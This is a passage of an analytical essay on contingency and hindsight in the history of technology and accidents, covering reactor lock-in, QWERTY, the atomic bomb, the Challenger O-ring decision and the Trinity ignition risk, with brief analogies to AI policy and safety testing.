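In the first order, the sixth buyer prefers B by taste but buys A, because A is now worth 8 + 4 = 12 to that buyer and B only 10 + 1 = 11. A ends up with nine of the ten sales. In the reverse order, B gets nine, although the buyers and their tastes are the same. Interviewing all ten buyers beforehand would not have shown which technology would take over, or whether either would, because the result depends on the order in which they arrive. If R and S buyers had alternated, the sales would have split five to five.

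If each new buyer is equally likely to be of either kind, A's lead rises or falls by one with each sale until it reaches 3 or −3. From an even start, this takes 3 × 3 = 9 buyers on average, and each technology wins half the time. If A starts x sales ahead, its chance of winning is (x + 3) / 6. A head start of one sale gives it a 67% chance, and a head start of two gives it 83%. Light water resembles a technology with a head start, which the navy provided, so an observer in 1957 could reasonably have bet on it without thinking it was the best reactor.

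Arthur defines "historical small events" as those outside the observer's knowledge. He doesn't claim that the events which decide a contest are random in themselves. Rickover's choice was not a small decision, and a naval historian can explain it. It was accidental only in the sense that it had little to do with which reactor would make the cheapest electricity.

The result also depends on increasing returns, which means that a technology improves as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power can have diminishing returns, because it gets more expensive as engineers use up the best sites for dams. If both competing technologies have diminishing returns, buyers turn to whichever has fallen behind, and the effects of which buyers happened to come first average out. A historian who thinks the final market shares were predictable may then be right. When returns are increasing, Arthur warns against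 explaining a winner by its superiority, because the technology may have become superior through use.

### Whether the wrong design won

Arthur's model also allows a worse technology to win. In one example, A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with every ten sales, while B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3. Each buyer picks A, although B would become more valuable than A after 30 sales. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that anyone who knew this could make money by fixing it. On Arthur's figures, an owner of B could pay 6 to each of the first ten buyers and 3 to each of the next ten, a total of 90. B would then be worth as much as an unsold A and would improve faster with further sales. They argue that a bad choice that someone could profitably correct will last only if some people know enough to see the mistake and yet fail to exploit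 it.

This objection is weaker for reactors. Nobody in 1960 knew how a fully developed heavy-water or sodium reactor would compare with a light-water one, so nobody could profit from knowing. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that people may come to regret such a choice, but they don't call it inefficient, because the buyers did as well as they could with what they knew.

The most famous supposed example of an inferior technology winning is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that it prevailed because typing schools taught touch-typing on it first, and later shut out the more efficient Dvorak layout. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that Dvorak was better. Puffert agrees that the experiments behind the most dramatic claims were dubious. The studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite give Dvorak an advantage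 of 2 to 6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for this kind of lock-in in the laboratory and concluded that the danger lay "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. Yet the online appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* still uses QWERTY as an example. People keep citing it partly because it is vivid and everyone has a keyboard to hand.

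A stronger case, which fewer people cite, is the small, antiquated coal wagon that British railways used until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert reports an estimate that larger wagons and matching equipment would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But the wagons had many owners, whose rights the law protected, and the railways would have saved little until most of the small wagons were gone. The change came after the government nationalised the railways and the mines. Liebowitz and Margolis could still reply that reforming the ownership rules earlier might have cost more than it was worth, and nobody seems to have calculated whether it would have.

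David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replies that the critics confuse path dependence with inefficiency. He defines a path-dependent process as one that cannot shake free of its history, and rightly insists that such a process need not be inefficient. In the run of ten buyers, neither technology was better, but the winner still depended on the order in which the buyers arrived. Similarly, if QWERTY is as good as Dvorak, the market may not have failed, but another keyboard could still have won.

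### Tests for a counterfactual

David adds that judging how much history mattered in a given case means specifying a counterfactual, which is hard to do well. The political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed tests for counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). A good counterfactual starts from a clearly stated change (the antecedent), which should be small and leave as much of real history in place as possible. The steps from that change to the supposed result have to fit the known facts and well-supported theory. The counterfactual should also have further implications that somebody can check.

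Railway gauges provide an easy example. George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he was used to that width from a mining tramway. It became the most common gauge in the world. Puffert notes that Stephenson's rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Hiring the rivals instead would have been a clear, small change. It is also plausible that their gauge would then have spread, because later railways nearly always matched the lines they connected to. This explanation implies that other gauges should have taken hold where other people made the first decision, and they did. By the 1870s, six gauges were in wide use in North America.

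The preference for small changes biases counterfactuals towards small causes. The Second World War may be the most important cause of the atomic bomb, but removing it from the bomb's history would mean rewriting nearly everything else.

### What was inevitable about the bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Five countries worked on a bomb during the war, and the United States had tested one by July 1945. Someone who calls the bomb inevitable might mean only that it would have existed eventually, or might be making the much stronger claim that it would have existed by 1945, in the same form and under the same control.

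The claim that someone would eventually have built an atomic bomb passes the tests easily. If Hahn and Strassmann had missed fission, somebody else would very probably have found it within a year or two. Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavle Savić were studying the same reaction in Paris and had come close, and when the news reached other physicists in January 1939, several laboratories confirmed it within weeks. After the discovery, any rich state with uranium and good physicists could have tried to build a bomb, and over several decades one probably would have succeeded.

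The date was much less certain. In 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and misread the results. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken apart. If physicists had followed up on her suggestion, several governments could have had four more years to work on a bomb before the war.

A delay is just as easy to imagine. In the summer of 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, put the report in a safe. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States in August, found out what had happened and urged the Americans to act. If Oliphant had stayed at home, the programme might have lost several months. The bomb was ready only weeks before Japan surrendered, so with that delay the war might have ended first, although it might also have gone on longer without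 the bomb. If this story is right, well-informed people at the time should have doubted that anyone could finish soon enough, and some did. The German army gave up its leading role in uranium research in 1942 because it had concluded that the research wouldn't produce a weapon in time to matter.

It's harder to say what would have followed. Congress might have refused to pay for such a programme in peacetime. The 1949 Soviet test doesn't show that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb independently, because Stalin gave the project top priority only after Hiroshima, and spies had supplied the American plutonium design that the first Soviet bomb copied.

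Physics limited the form an atomic bomb could take, since any early one would have needed highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The bomb's form therefore depended less on accident than the choice of reactor did, although physics did not determine whether anyone would drop it on a city.

Control of nuclear technology was unsettled for a while. Hatz describes how the physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt, and how the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the forerunner of the Baruch Plan, proposed an international monopoly of dangerous nuclear activities. Such a monopoly was probably never likely, but control within the United States could more easily have turned out differently. Congress considered a bill that would have given military officers a large role before it settled on a civilian commission in 1946.

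### Inventions that several people made

People who think technologies are inevitable often point to simultaneous invention. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, among them calculus and natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton (1961), in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, drew on 264 such cases, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. Merton argued that independent multiple discovery was the normal pattern, and that many discoveries credited to one person had other people pursuing them who stopped when they saw the result in print.

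Merton may have been right about that, but the lists can't establish it. A discovery gets onto them only if at least two people made it, which is selecting on the dependent variable. The lists leave out discoveries that only one person made, and there is no way to list the ones that nobody made. Derek de Solla Price (1963), in *Little Science, Big Science*, compared Merton's counts with those from a game in which a thousand men each reach at random for one of a thousand apples. On average, two men reach for the same apple in 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15, which is close to what Merton found. But 368 apples are reached for by exactly one man, and another 368 by nobody.

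Figures like Merton's are therefore compatible with more than a third of the available discoveries going unmade. Those discoveries might still be made later, since only about 135 of the original apples would remain untouched if the men tried again. The game is also unrealistic because some discoveries are much easier to reach than others. Still, it shows that many simultaneous discoveries can occur even when any particular discovery might easily have come much later.

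Simultaneous invention is good evidence that if one inventor had died young, somebody else with the same instruments and journals would have invented the same thing fairly soon. It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened without those instruments and journals. The five wartime bomb programmes, for example, all started from the same discovery, so they were not five independent attempts at invention.

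### Alternatives that seem too likely

Imagining how history could have gone differently is supposed to counteract creeping determinism, but it can also make people overestimate the alternatives. For *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow (2001) asked experts to estimate how likely a peaceful ending and a more violent one had been at successive points in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The two probabilities should add up to 100% at each point. Some experts first divided the violent endings into more specific possibilities and considered each in turn. This led them to give violence a higher probability, and their totals came to well over 100%. Experts with a more open-minded style of thinking were more susceptible to this effect, although they were also less inclined to see the past as inevitable.

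The students whom Sanna and colleagues asked to list ten alternatives made the opposite error and became surer of the outcome they had read about. This may be because alternatives came to mind less easily for them than for experts, who can picture a nuclear exchange over Cuba without much effort.

Enthusiasts for other reactors could make the experts' mistake. Suppose someone considers each design in turn and decides that heavy water had a 30% chance of dominating, gas cooling 30%, sodium 25% and light water 40%. Each figure might sound reasonable, but they add up to 125%. Scaling them down to total 100% would give light water 32%, but rescaling doesn't show which of the four stories was too persuasive. Checking the total is still useful because it reveals an error that people can't see when they consider one design at a time.

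### Recent claims about AI

Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, argues in *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025) that AI systems able to replace human workers entirely are coming, whatever people would prefer. Its evidence includes simultaneous inventions and the similar technologies of civilisations that had no contact with each other. Isolated civilisations are better evidence than Merton's lists because they shared much less, although picking out what they had in common raises the same selection problem. These similarities support the claim that broad kinds of technology eventually appear, but they are weak evidence about when, since farming and writing appeared thousands of years apart in different places. They also don't show that AI will replace workers instead of being a tool for them. For that, Mechanize relies on a separate argument about economic incentives.

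Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, distinguished between these claims in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that nobody can stop AI's progress, but that people can change the order in which they build things, what they use them for and how they introduce them. The history of reactors fits this fairly well. It also suggests that steering a technology gets harder with time, because a subsidy that would have changed the outcome of Arthur's contest at the second sale would have no effect at the two-hundredth.

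In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei went further, arguing that even slowing AI down substantially is not realistic. He argued that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. This is a claim about when AI will be built. Close competition supports it when a single company is deciding whether to stop, but supports it less when several decide together, because companies that depend on similar chips and research can also face the same restrictions. Whether authoritarian governments would continue is a political forecast that simultaneous invention can't settle.

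In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman gave a different reason for confidence. He argued that the scientific insight, the least likely part of the work, has already happened. If so, AI developers are in something like the position of nuclear physicists in early 1939. That would make eventual success much more likely and narrow the range of likely dates. But those physicists could not have known which country would build the bomb first, or whether anyone would finish before the war ended.

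## The Challenger disaster as first told and as investigated in depth

After an accident, people most easily imagine that somebody in charge could have prevented it. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on January 28, 1986, killing the seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the two booster rockets. In the usual account, the first story, engineers knew that the O-rings would fail in the cold, and managers overruled them to keep to a schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years reading the documents and arrived at a second story, in which engineers and managers had together been accepting damaged O-rings since 1981.

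### The night before the launch

Much of the first story is accurate. On the evening of January 27, with cold weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA by telephone not to launch with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. According to testimony before the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the company's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that under that limit NASA might not be able to launch until April.

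Thiokol's staff then left the line for half an hour. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his position. Roger Boisjoly was one of the two engineers who argued hardest against the launch. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, he recalled that Mason had asked in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. NASA launched the next morning at 31°F (−1°C). The officials with the final say never heard about the argument, because Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, had decided not to report it to them.

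But the engineers did not know that the seals would fail. Boisjoly testified that he could not quantify his concern and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness" in the existing data. Someone on the call pointed out that soot had got past the O-rings on a flight in October 1985, when the joints were at 75°F. Lund said he was worried about the unknown. Both men remembered that NASA seemed to want proof that the launch was unsafe, when normally the company had to prove that it was safe. Nobody could have proved that it was unsafe. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, told Boisjoly that a proof that every seal would fail would have been wrong, since five of them held.

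### Adding the undamaged flights

Participants in the discussion that night compared the seven flights on which O-rings in the field joints, which connect the segments of each booster, showed erosion, soot or signs of heat. The original plot, which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, is U-shaped. The flight at 53°F had the most damage, the one at 75°F came next, and the five in between had one damaged ring each. Several participants concluded that the record contained no evidence of a temperature effect. Cherry speculates that if the 75°F flight had had one damaged ring instead of two, people might have read even this incomplete plot correctly.

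Leaving out the undamaged flights is a case of selecting on the dependent variable. NASA had flown 24 missions and recovered the boosters from 23 of them. Using the temperatures listed in a textbook chapter, *Case study*, the full record looks like this:

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 |

The Commission reported O-ring damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. But that 20 includes a June 1982 flight whose boosters sank, so nobody knows whether its O-rings were damaged. The correct count is 3 of 19.

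Suppose damage had nothing to do with temperature. Any four of the 23 flights were then equally likely to be the four coldest, and there are 8,855 ways to choose four flights from 23. Only 35 of those choices consist entirely of damaged flights, because there are 35 ways to choose four from seven. The chance that all four of the coldest flights would have damage is 35 / 8,855, or 0.4%. (Counting the lost boosters as undamaged would make it 35 in 10,626.)

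That figure overstates the evidence, because the dividing line at about 65°F was chosen after seeing the results. With a line at 60°F, only three flights count as cold, and the chance that all three would have damage, as they did, is 2%. With a line just above 67°F, eight flights count as cold, four of them damaged, and the chance of at least that many is 16%. A standard rank test, which orders all 23 flights by temperature and needs no dividing line, gives about 2%. This is still decent evidence against coincidence, but much weaker than 0.4%.

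The result also depends on counting only field joints. The boosters had similar O-rings where the nozzle was attached, and 14 of the 23 flights had damage or signs of heat in at least one kind of joint. There is an 11% chance that the four coldest flights would all be among those 14. The choice of field joints was not purely hindsight, though, because Thiokol had named the field joint as the greatest potential risk in August 1985. Its concern was that the joint's backup O-ring might lose contact with the metal while the motor was firing.

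The pressure used in leak tests might also explain what looks like an effect of cold. Before each launch, technicians blew air between the O-rings to check for leaks, and in 1984 NASA raised the pressure for field joints to 200 pounds per square inch. Engineers suspected that the air was making holes in the protective putty, through which hot gas could then reach the rings. All four cold flights came after the pressure increase, but the link with temperature remains when the earlier flights are excluded. Of the 15 flights at the higher pressure, six had field-joint damage, including all four cold ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four being among the six would be 15 in 1,365, or 1.1%.

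In a fuller analysis, the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* (1988) fitted a curve relating erosion in each field joint to temperature and pressure. Only temperature had a statistically significant effect. The fitted chance of erosion at 31°F was 95% per joint, but the 90% interval ran from 50% to 100%, because 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any flight in the data. The analysis counted only erosion, so it left out the soot that passed the rings without eroding them on a 75°F flight, which fits poorly with the temperature effect.

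For erosion to destroy a shuttle, gas also had to get past the first ring, which had happened in 7 of 24 eroded joints, and then damage the second, which had happened in 2 of those 7. The second ring then had to fail, which had never happened, so there were no data on how likely that was. If a damaged second ring failed one time in four, the chance of losing a field joint on the flight was between 1% and 12%. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, whose 1989 paper Cherry excerpts, estimated from the same 23 flights that the chance of a catastrophic failure at 31°F was at least 13%. Waiting for 60°F would have cut it to roughly 2%.

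A 13% risk is unacceptably high for a crewed flight, but Challenger was still likely to survive. If it had, the managers could have cited a successful launch at 31°F the next time an engineer worried about the cold.

A reviewer of the design critic Edward Tufte, quoted in *Representation and Misrepresentation*, wrote that "a simple graph" of damage against temperature could have saved the crew. The essay disputes this and argues that Tufte judged the engineers unfairly. The criticism of their analysis seems fair for the night before the launch, when they were discussing temperature. It seems much less fair for the preceding months, when someone looking for a pattern could have plotted damage against pressure, putty or type of joint. Even a perfect graph would have shown a risk, not the proof of failure that NASA seemed to want. Many accurate numbers also suggested that the joints were safe.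 In one chart from NASA's record of the hearings, only 6 of 171 field joints had any erosion of the first ring, and every one of them had sealed.

### How damage became acceptable

The second story starts in 1977, when the company and the agency were on opposite sides. Thiokol had expected pressure inside the booster to squeeze the joint closed, but a test that year showed the joint opening. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant trouble, while Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Ray wrote two memos, which his superior signed, warning of a catastrophic failure. The Commission found no reply to either.

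Hot gas was never supposed to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them by 0.053 inches, the most found in any field joint before the accident. The next few flights had no such damage in the field joints. In December 1982 NASA formally accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup, which meant that a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required backups, so officials signed a waiver the following March. Many of them still believed the backup would nearly always work.

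After more erosion in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA treated the difference as a safety margin, though it was only about 5%, and recorded that the problem need not stop further launches. Later tests found that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, which made the margin seem larger. In 1985, after the first ring in a nozzle joint failed and gas eroded the second, NASA imposed a formal bar on launching, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. That August, Thiokol and Marshall told headquarters that the seals needed fixing quickly but that it was safe to keep flying in the meantime. Five days before Challenger's last launch, the problem was marked closed in NASA's tracking system. The Thiokol engineer who had requested the closure testified that he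 did so "because I was asked to do it".

Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the accident resulted from mistake, not misconduct. The official inquiry and the press had suggested that managers were what she calls amoral calculators, people whose weighing of costs and benefits is so tainted by self-interest, economics or politics that they do harm or knowingly do wrong (Vaughan, 1998, *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*). She had set out to study rule-breaking at NASA, but according to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she came to call the violations "alleged" and went further back into the history of the decisions.

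Vaughan calls what she found the normalization of deviance, meaning that people gradually redefine an anomaly as normal. In her chapter in *NASA Cultures*, she argues that this process depends on how warnings arrive. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one without. Others were weak, like the damage on the very cold flight of January 1985, which people blamed on weather they did not expect to see again. By late 1985 damage was so frequent that it had become routine. Each decision relied on the one before it, and each safe landing seemed to confirm it. Experiments on near misses have since reproduced this effect of safe landings with NASA staff. Senior officials who might have objected relied on the project's own engineers for information. Vaughan adds that tight budgets and an ambitious schedule made it hard to stop for a problem the shuttle seemed to tolerate,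 although NASA did stop for clearer dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct.

In its official report, the Commission came very close to Vaughan's thesis. It devoted a chapter to the history of the joint and wrote that NASA and Thiokol had responded to damage by increasing the amount they considered acceptable. Vaughan credits the report with going well beyond earlier investigations, but objects that it blamed middle managers and poor procedures and paid too little attention to the budgets that the White House and Congress had imposed.

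Vaughan's best evidence that this matters is the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. After Challenger, NASA changed its launch rules, brought astronauts into management and set up a new safety office. Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and fatally damaged Columbia's wing. Foam had been hitting the shuttle since its first flight, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. Much of the earlier system was still in place, because the new safety office had no real authority over the old ones and NASA had cut safety staff after an initial increase. This fits her account well, but it isn't independent confirmation, because she worked for the board that investigated Columbia and largely wrote the chapter of its report comparing the two accidents.

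### Famous accidents and ordinary ones

The terms "first story" and "second story" come from medicine. *A Tale of Two Stories* (Cook, Woods and Miller, 1998) describes a workshop where about 20 specialists in human performance met a similar number of people from American health care. They compared famous, "celebrated" accidents with "uncelebrated" problems that researchers had studied closely.

In one of the celebrated accidents, a surgeon amputated the wrong leg of Willie King, a Florida man. The state revoked the surgeon's licence, partly to send a message to others. Cook and Woods point out that the body's symmetry makes this mistake a known risk, and that hospitals have several safeguards against it. In King's case, all of them failed at once. If investigators stop at the surgeon, they won't find out why the safeguards failed, and the same gaps may remain for the next surgeon.

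Cook and Woods blame hindsight bias and outcome bias for stopping inquiries at "human error", which they think should be where the investigation starts. Once people know that a patient died, whoever was closest to the patient appears to have ignored obvious warnings, and that person's error feels like a complete explanation.

Their first uncelebrated case concerns gallbladder surgery. In the older operation, a surgeon made one large cut and could see and handle the organs directly. The newer one is done through a few small cuts while the surgeon watches a video screen. The new method spread quickly because patients have less pain and go home sooner, but injuries to the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine, became more frequent and more severe. A patient with a bad injury to this duct may eventually need a liver transplant.

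Surgeons who cut the common duct by mistake believe they have identified the correct duct, so advising them to identify it before cutting is useless on its own. Inexperienced surgeons caused more injuries, but that doesn't explain what experienced ones do better. A surgeon who can't make out the anatomy can switch to the old operation, though this means a larger wound and a slower recovery. To study how surgeons make that choice, Cynthia Dominguez and colleagues showed 20 surgeons and trainees the video of a difficult operation, exactly as the original surgeon had seen it on the screen. The participants described what they thought was happening, what they expected next and how comfortable they felt about continuing, and the researchers stopped the tape at set points to question them.

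This method avoids much of the trouble with hindsight because it records people's judgements while the case is still unfolding. The research pointed to better visual aids, training in when to switch and changes in how hospitals organise the work, none of which would have come from punishing one surgeon. But a single hard case can reveal only how surgeons think, not how often they get into difficulty. Cook and Woods also chose their uncelebrated cases because good research on them existed, so these cases, like the famous ones, are not a random sample.

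### Whether the second story excuses people

The title of Robert Allinson's review of Vaughan's book, *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto: The Banality and the Inevitability of Evil*, sums up a common objection. If everyone was a cog in an organisation that made disaster likely, it is hard to see whom to hold responsible. Some evidence supports this objection. Reinartz was free to telephone his superiors. Mulloy told the Commission that everybody knew about the O-ring problem, but the Commission found that the launch reviews for Challenger had not mentioned it.

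The usual reply is that explaining a decision does not excuse it. The You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, an entry in an online guide to AI, reports that Vaughan's later work makes this argument. It seems right. A manager can be at fault for a choice that most people in the same job would also have made, and replacing that manager would then do little to prevent the next accident. But the reply does not settle whether these managers acted in good faith. That depends on what they knew and whom they told, and the documents are better evidence of this than any theory of organisations.

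A more serious objection is that a second story can explain any accident. Every shuttle flight had anomalies, and engineers accepted most of them without disaster. After an accident, an investigator can always find the anomaly responsible and trace the meetings at which people approved it. Vaughan finds normalization in both shuttle accidents, even though worried engineers left a trail of memos about the O-rings and no similar trail about the foam. A proper test of the theory would start with a list of anomalies accepted before any accident and check whether those accepted by repeatedly loosening a limit went wrong more often than the rest. Her evidence about the O-rings is detailed and persuasive on how one group of people came to accept a danger, but it can't show how often groups that behave this way have accidents.

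### Challenger as a precedent for AI

Someone who cites the first story in an argument about AI will probably want to protect engineers who object to releasing a system and make sure their objections reach whoever decides. That is a sensible lesson from the night of January 27, when neither Boisjoly's objections nor Lund's original recommendation got past the middle levels of the organisation. These measures would not help in a case like the foam, where for years no engineer was alarmed enough to object.

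The second story directs attention to the years before a decision. Suppose an AI company says it will not release a model that fails a certain safety test. A model fails narrowly, the company investigates and decides the limit was too strict, and nothing bad follows. The next model fails by a little more. Each revision may be reasonable, as some of NASA's were, since a laboratory test did show that an O-ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing. It helps to check whether each change rests on a new test or only on the fact that nothing has gone wrong so far. A company can make that easier by recording the original limit and the reason for every change to it.

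The O-ring data also bear on proposals to collect reports of AI failures, such as the adverse event reporting system that the California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommended in 2025. If such a system gathers only failures, its users will have the same problem as the people who looked only at the seven flights with O-ring damage. They would need at least a sample of ordinary use, with the same facts recorded for each case, and somebody to investigate. Cook and Woods observed that medicine typically had no independent inquiries like those into American air accidents, and that they often had to rely on newspaper reports.

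## The Trinity test and judging gambles by their results

If Challenger had landed safely, few people today would criticise the decision to launch it in the cold. The Trinity test, the first of an atomic bomb, was a gamble that succeeded. On July 16, 1945, physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, exploded a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert. Three years earlier, some of them had feared that such a bomb might set the atmosphere on fire and kill everyone on Earth.

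### What the physicists calculated

Edward Teller asked at a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942 whether an atomic bomb could make the nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion, the joining of light nuclei, releases energy, but it needs enormous heat because nuclei repel each other. If each fusion produced enough heat to cause others, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took a train across the country to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe worked through the problem and found ignition "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. The historian Richard Rhodes says in Inverse's *Did Oppenheimer Really Worry About Setting the Atmosphere on Fire* that the first estimate had ignored how much the fuel had to be compressed as well as heated.

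Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report in August 1946, a year after the test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain how it works. Nitrogen fusion heats the air, while hot electrons give off X-rays, which carry energy away because the atmosphere is transparent to them. The fire can spread only if fusion adds energy faster than the X-rays remove it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately guessed high, assuming roughly that any two nuclei that touched would react. Even then, they found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

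They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor", and it fell below 3 at around 100 billion degrees. By their figures, heating enough air to that temperature would have required completely fissioning more than a thousand tonnes of fuel. The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and Wiescher and Langanke say bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees.

The three physicists still asked for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In the 1950s, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a purpose-built accelerator to measure the reactions and found fusion less likely than the report had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, showed that no explosion could start a self-spreading reaction in the Earth's air or oceans, so there had never been any danger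 of one. But whether the test was a reasonable gamble depends on what the physicists had good reason to believe in July 1945.

It is harder to establish how confidently the physicists had ruled out igniting the atmosphere before the test. Bethe told Horgan that the answer was "absolutely clear" by then, partly because Konopinski had already worked on the problem at Los Alamos, and Inverse also reports that Bethe's calculations had settled it years earlier. But Compton recalled deciding with Oppenheimer in 1942 that experiments were needed, and Wiescher and Langanke point out that the physicists had no measurements of the relevant reactions when they tested the bomb. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller wanted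 to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to exaggerate the difference. Fermi had jokingly taken bets at Trinity on whether the atmosphere would ignite. When the flash lasted longer than expected, James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

Bethe also sounded less certain at the time than he did later. Soon after the war he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea "seems extremely unlikely", according to Time. Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken" in the March issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. By 1991 he was calling the idea "absolute nonsense". The Oak Ridge measurements justified some of that extra confidence, and in 1946 he may just have been polite to worried readers. But people tend to remember their old forecasts as closer to what happened than they were, as Fischhoff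 and Beyth found with forecasts about Nixon's trips. The earlier statements are therefore better evidence of what Bethe thought at the time of the test.

### Three in a million

The number that people usually quote for the risk comes from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 after interviewing Compton, not from Bethe or the 1946 report, which contains no probability. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the article said Compton had decided that the project should go ahead only if the calculated chance of disaster was below three in a million.

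Later writers have reported this threshold as a calculated result and changed the number. Horgan writes that Compton approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million, a ninth of the original figure. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) repeats that version, and a blog post, *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025), corrects it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper on supervising AI, gives three in 100,000. The largest of these figures is 90 times the smallest.

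There are good reasons to doubt all of them. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that Compton had never seen the calculations. Engels and colleagues themselves call the story apocryphal. The physics doesn't naturally produce such a number either, because comparing energy losses with gains shows whether a fire can spread, not how likely it is to. Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run a chance of ending mankind, which is hard to reconcile with his accepting any such chance. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone means about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

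Compton may well have had some threshold in mind. But the figure comes from a journalist's report of a conversation 14 years after the test, so it shouldn't be cited as the Manhattan Project's estimate of the risk.

### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. The usual figures are a predicted yield of 6 megatons (6 million tons of TNT) and an actual yield of 15, two and a half times as much. Ord gives a prediction of 5 megatons and a yield three times as large. *Experiment in Annihilation*, an account from the 1950s, cites newspaper reports that 4 to 6 megatons were expected and about 14 were released.

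The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. Its designers at Los Alamos counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and treated lithium-7 as inert. But fast neutrons from the explosion broke up the lithium-7, which produced more tritium and made the blast much larger than they expected. Fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died.

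Ord uses this case to question whether the physicists had managed the risk at Trinity. He argues that the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1%, yet scientists from the same community later made a major error on a problem they had studied longer and understood better. He is glad that the Trinity physicists took Teller's concern seriously, but notes that secrecy kept outsiders from checking their work and that they had a strong motive to find their country's weapon safe to test.

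The possibility of an error in the calculation matters a great deal when the calculated risk is tiny. Suppose the physicists had calculated a risk of three in a million, with a 1% chance that the calculation was badly wrong and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it was. The total risk is then 0.99 × 0.000003 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 13 in a million. More than three quarters of that comes from the possibility of a mistake, so having someone else check the reasoning would help much more than refining the original figure.

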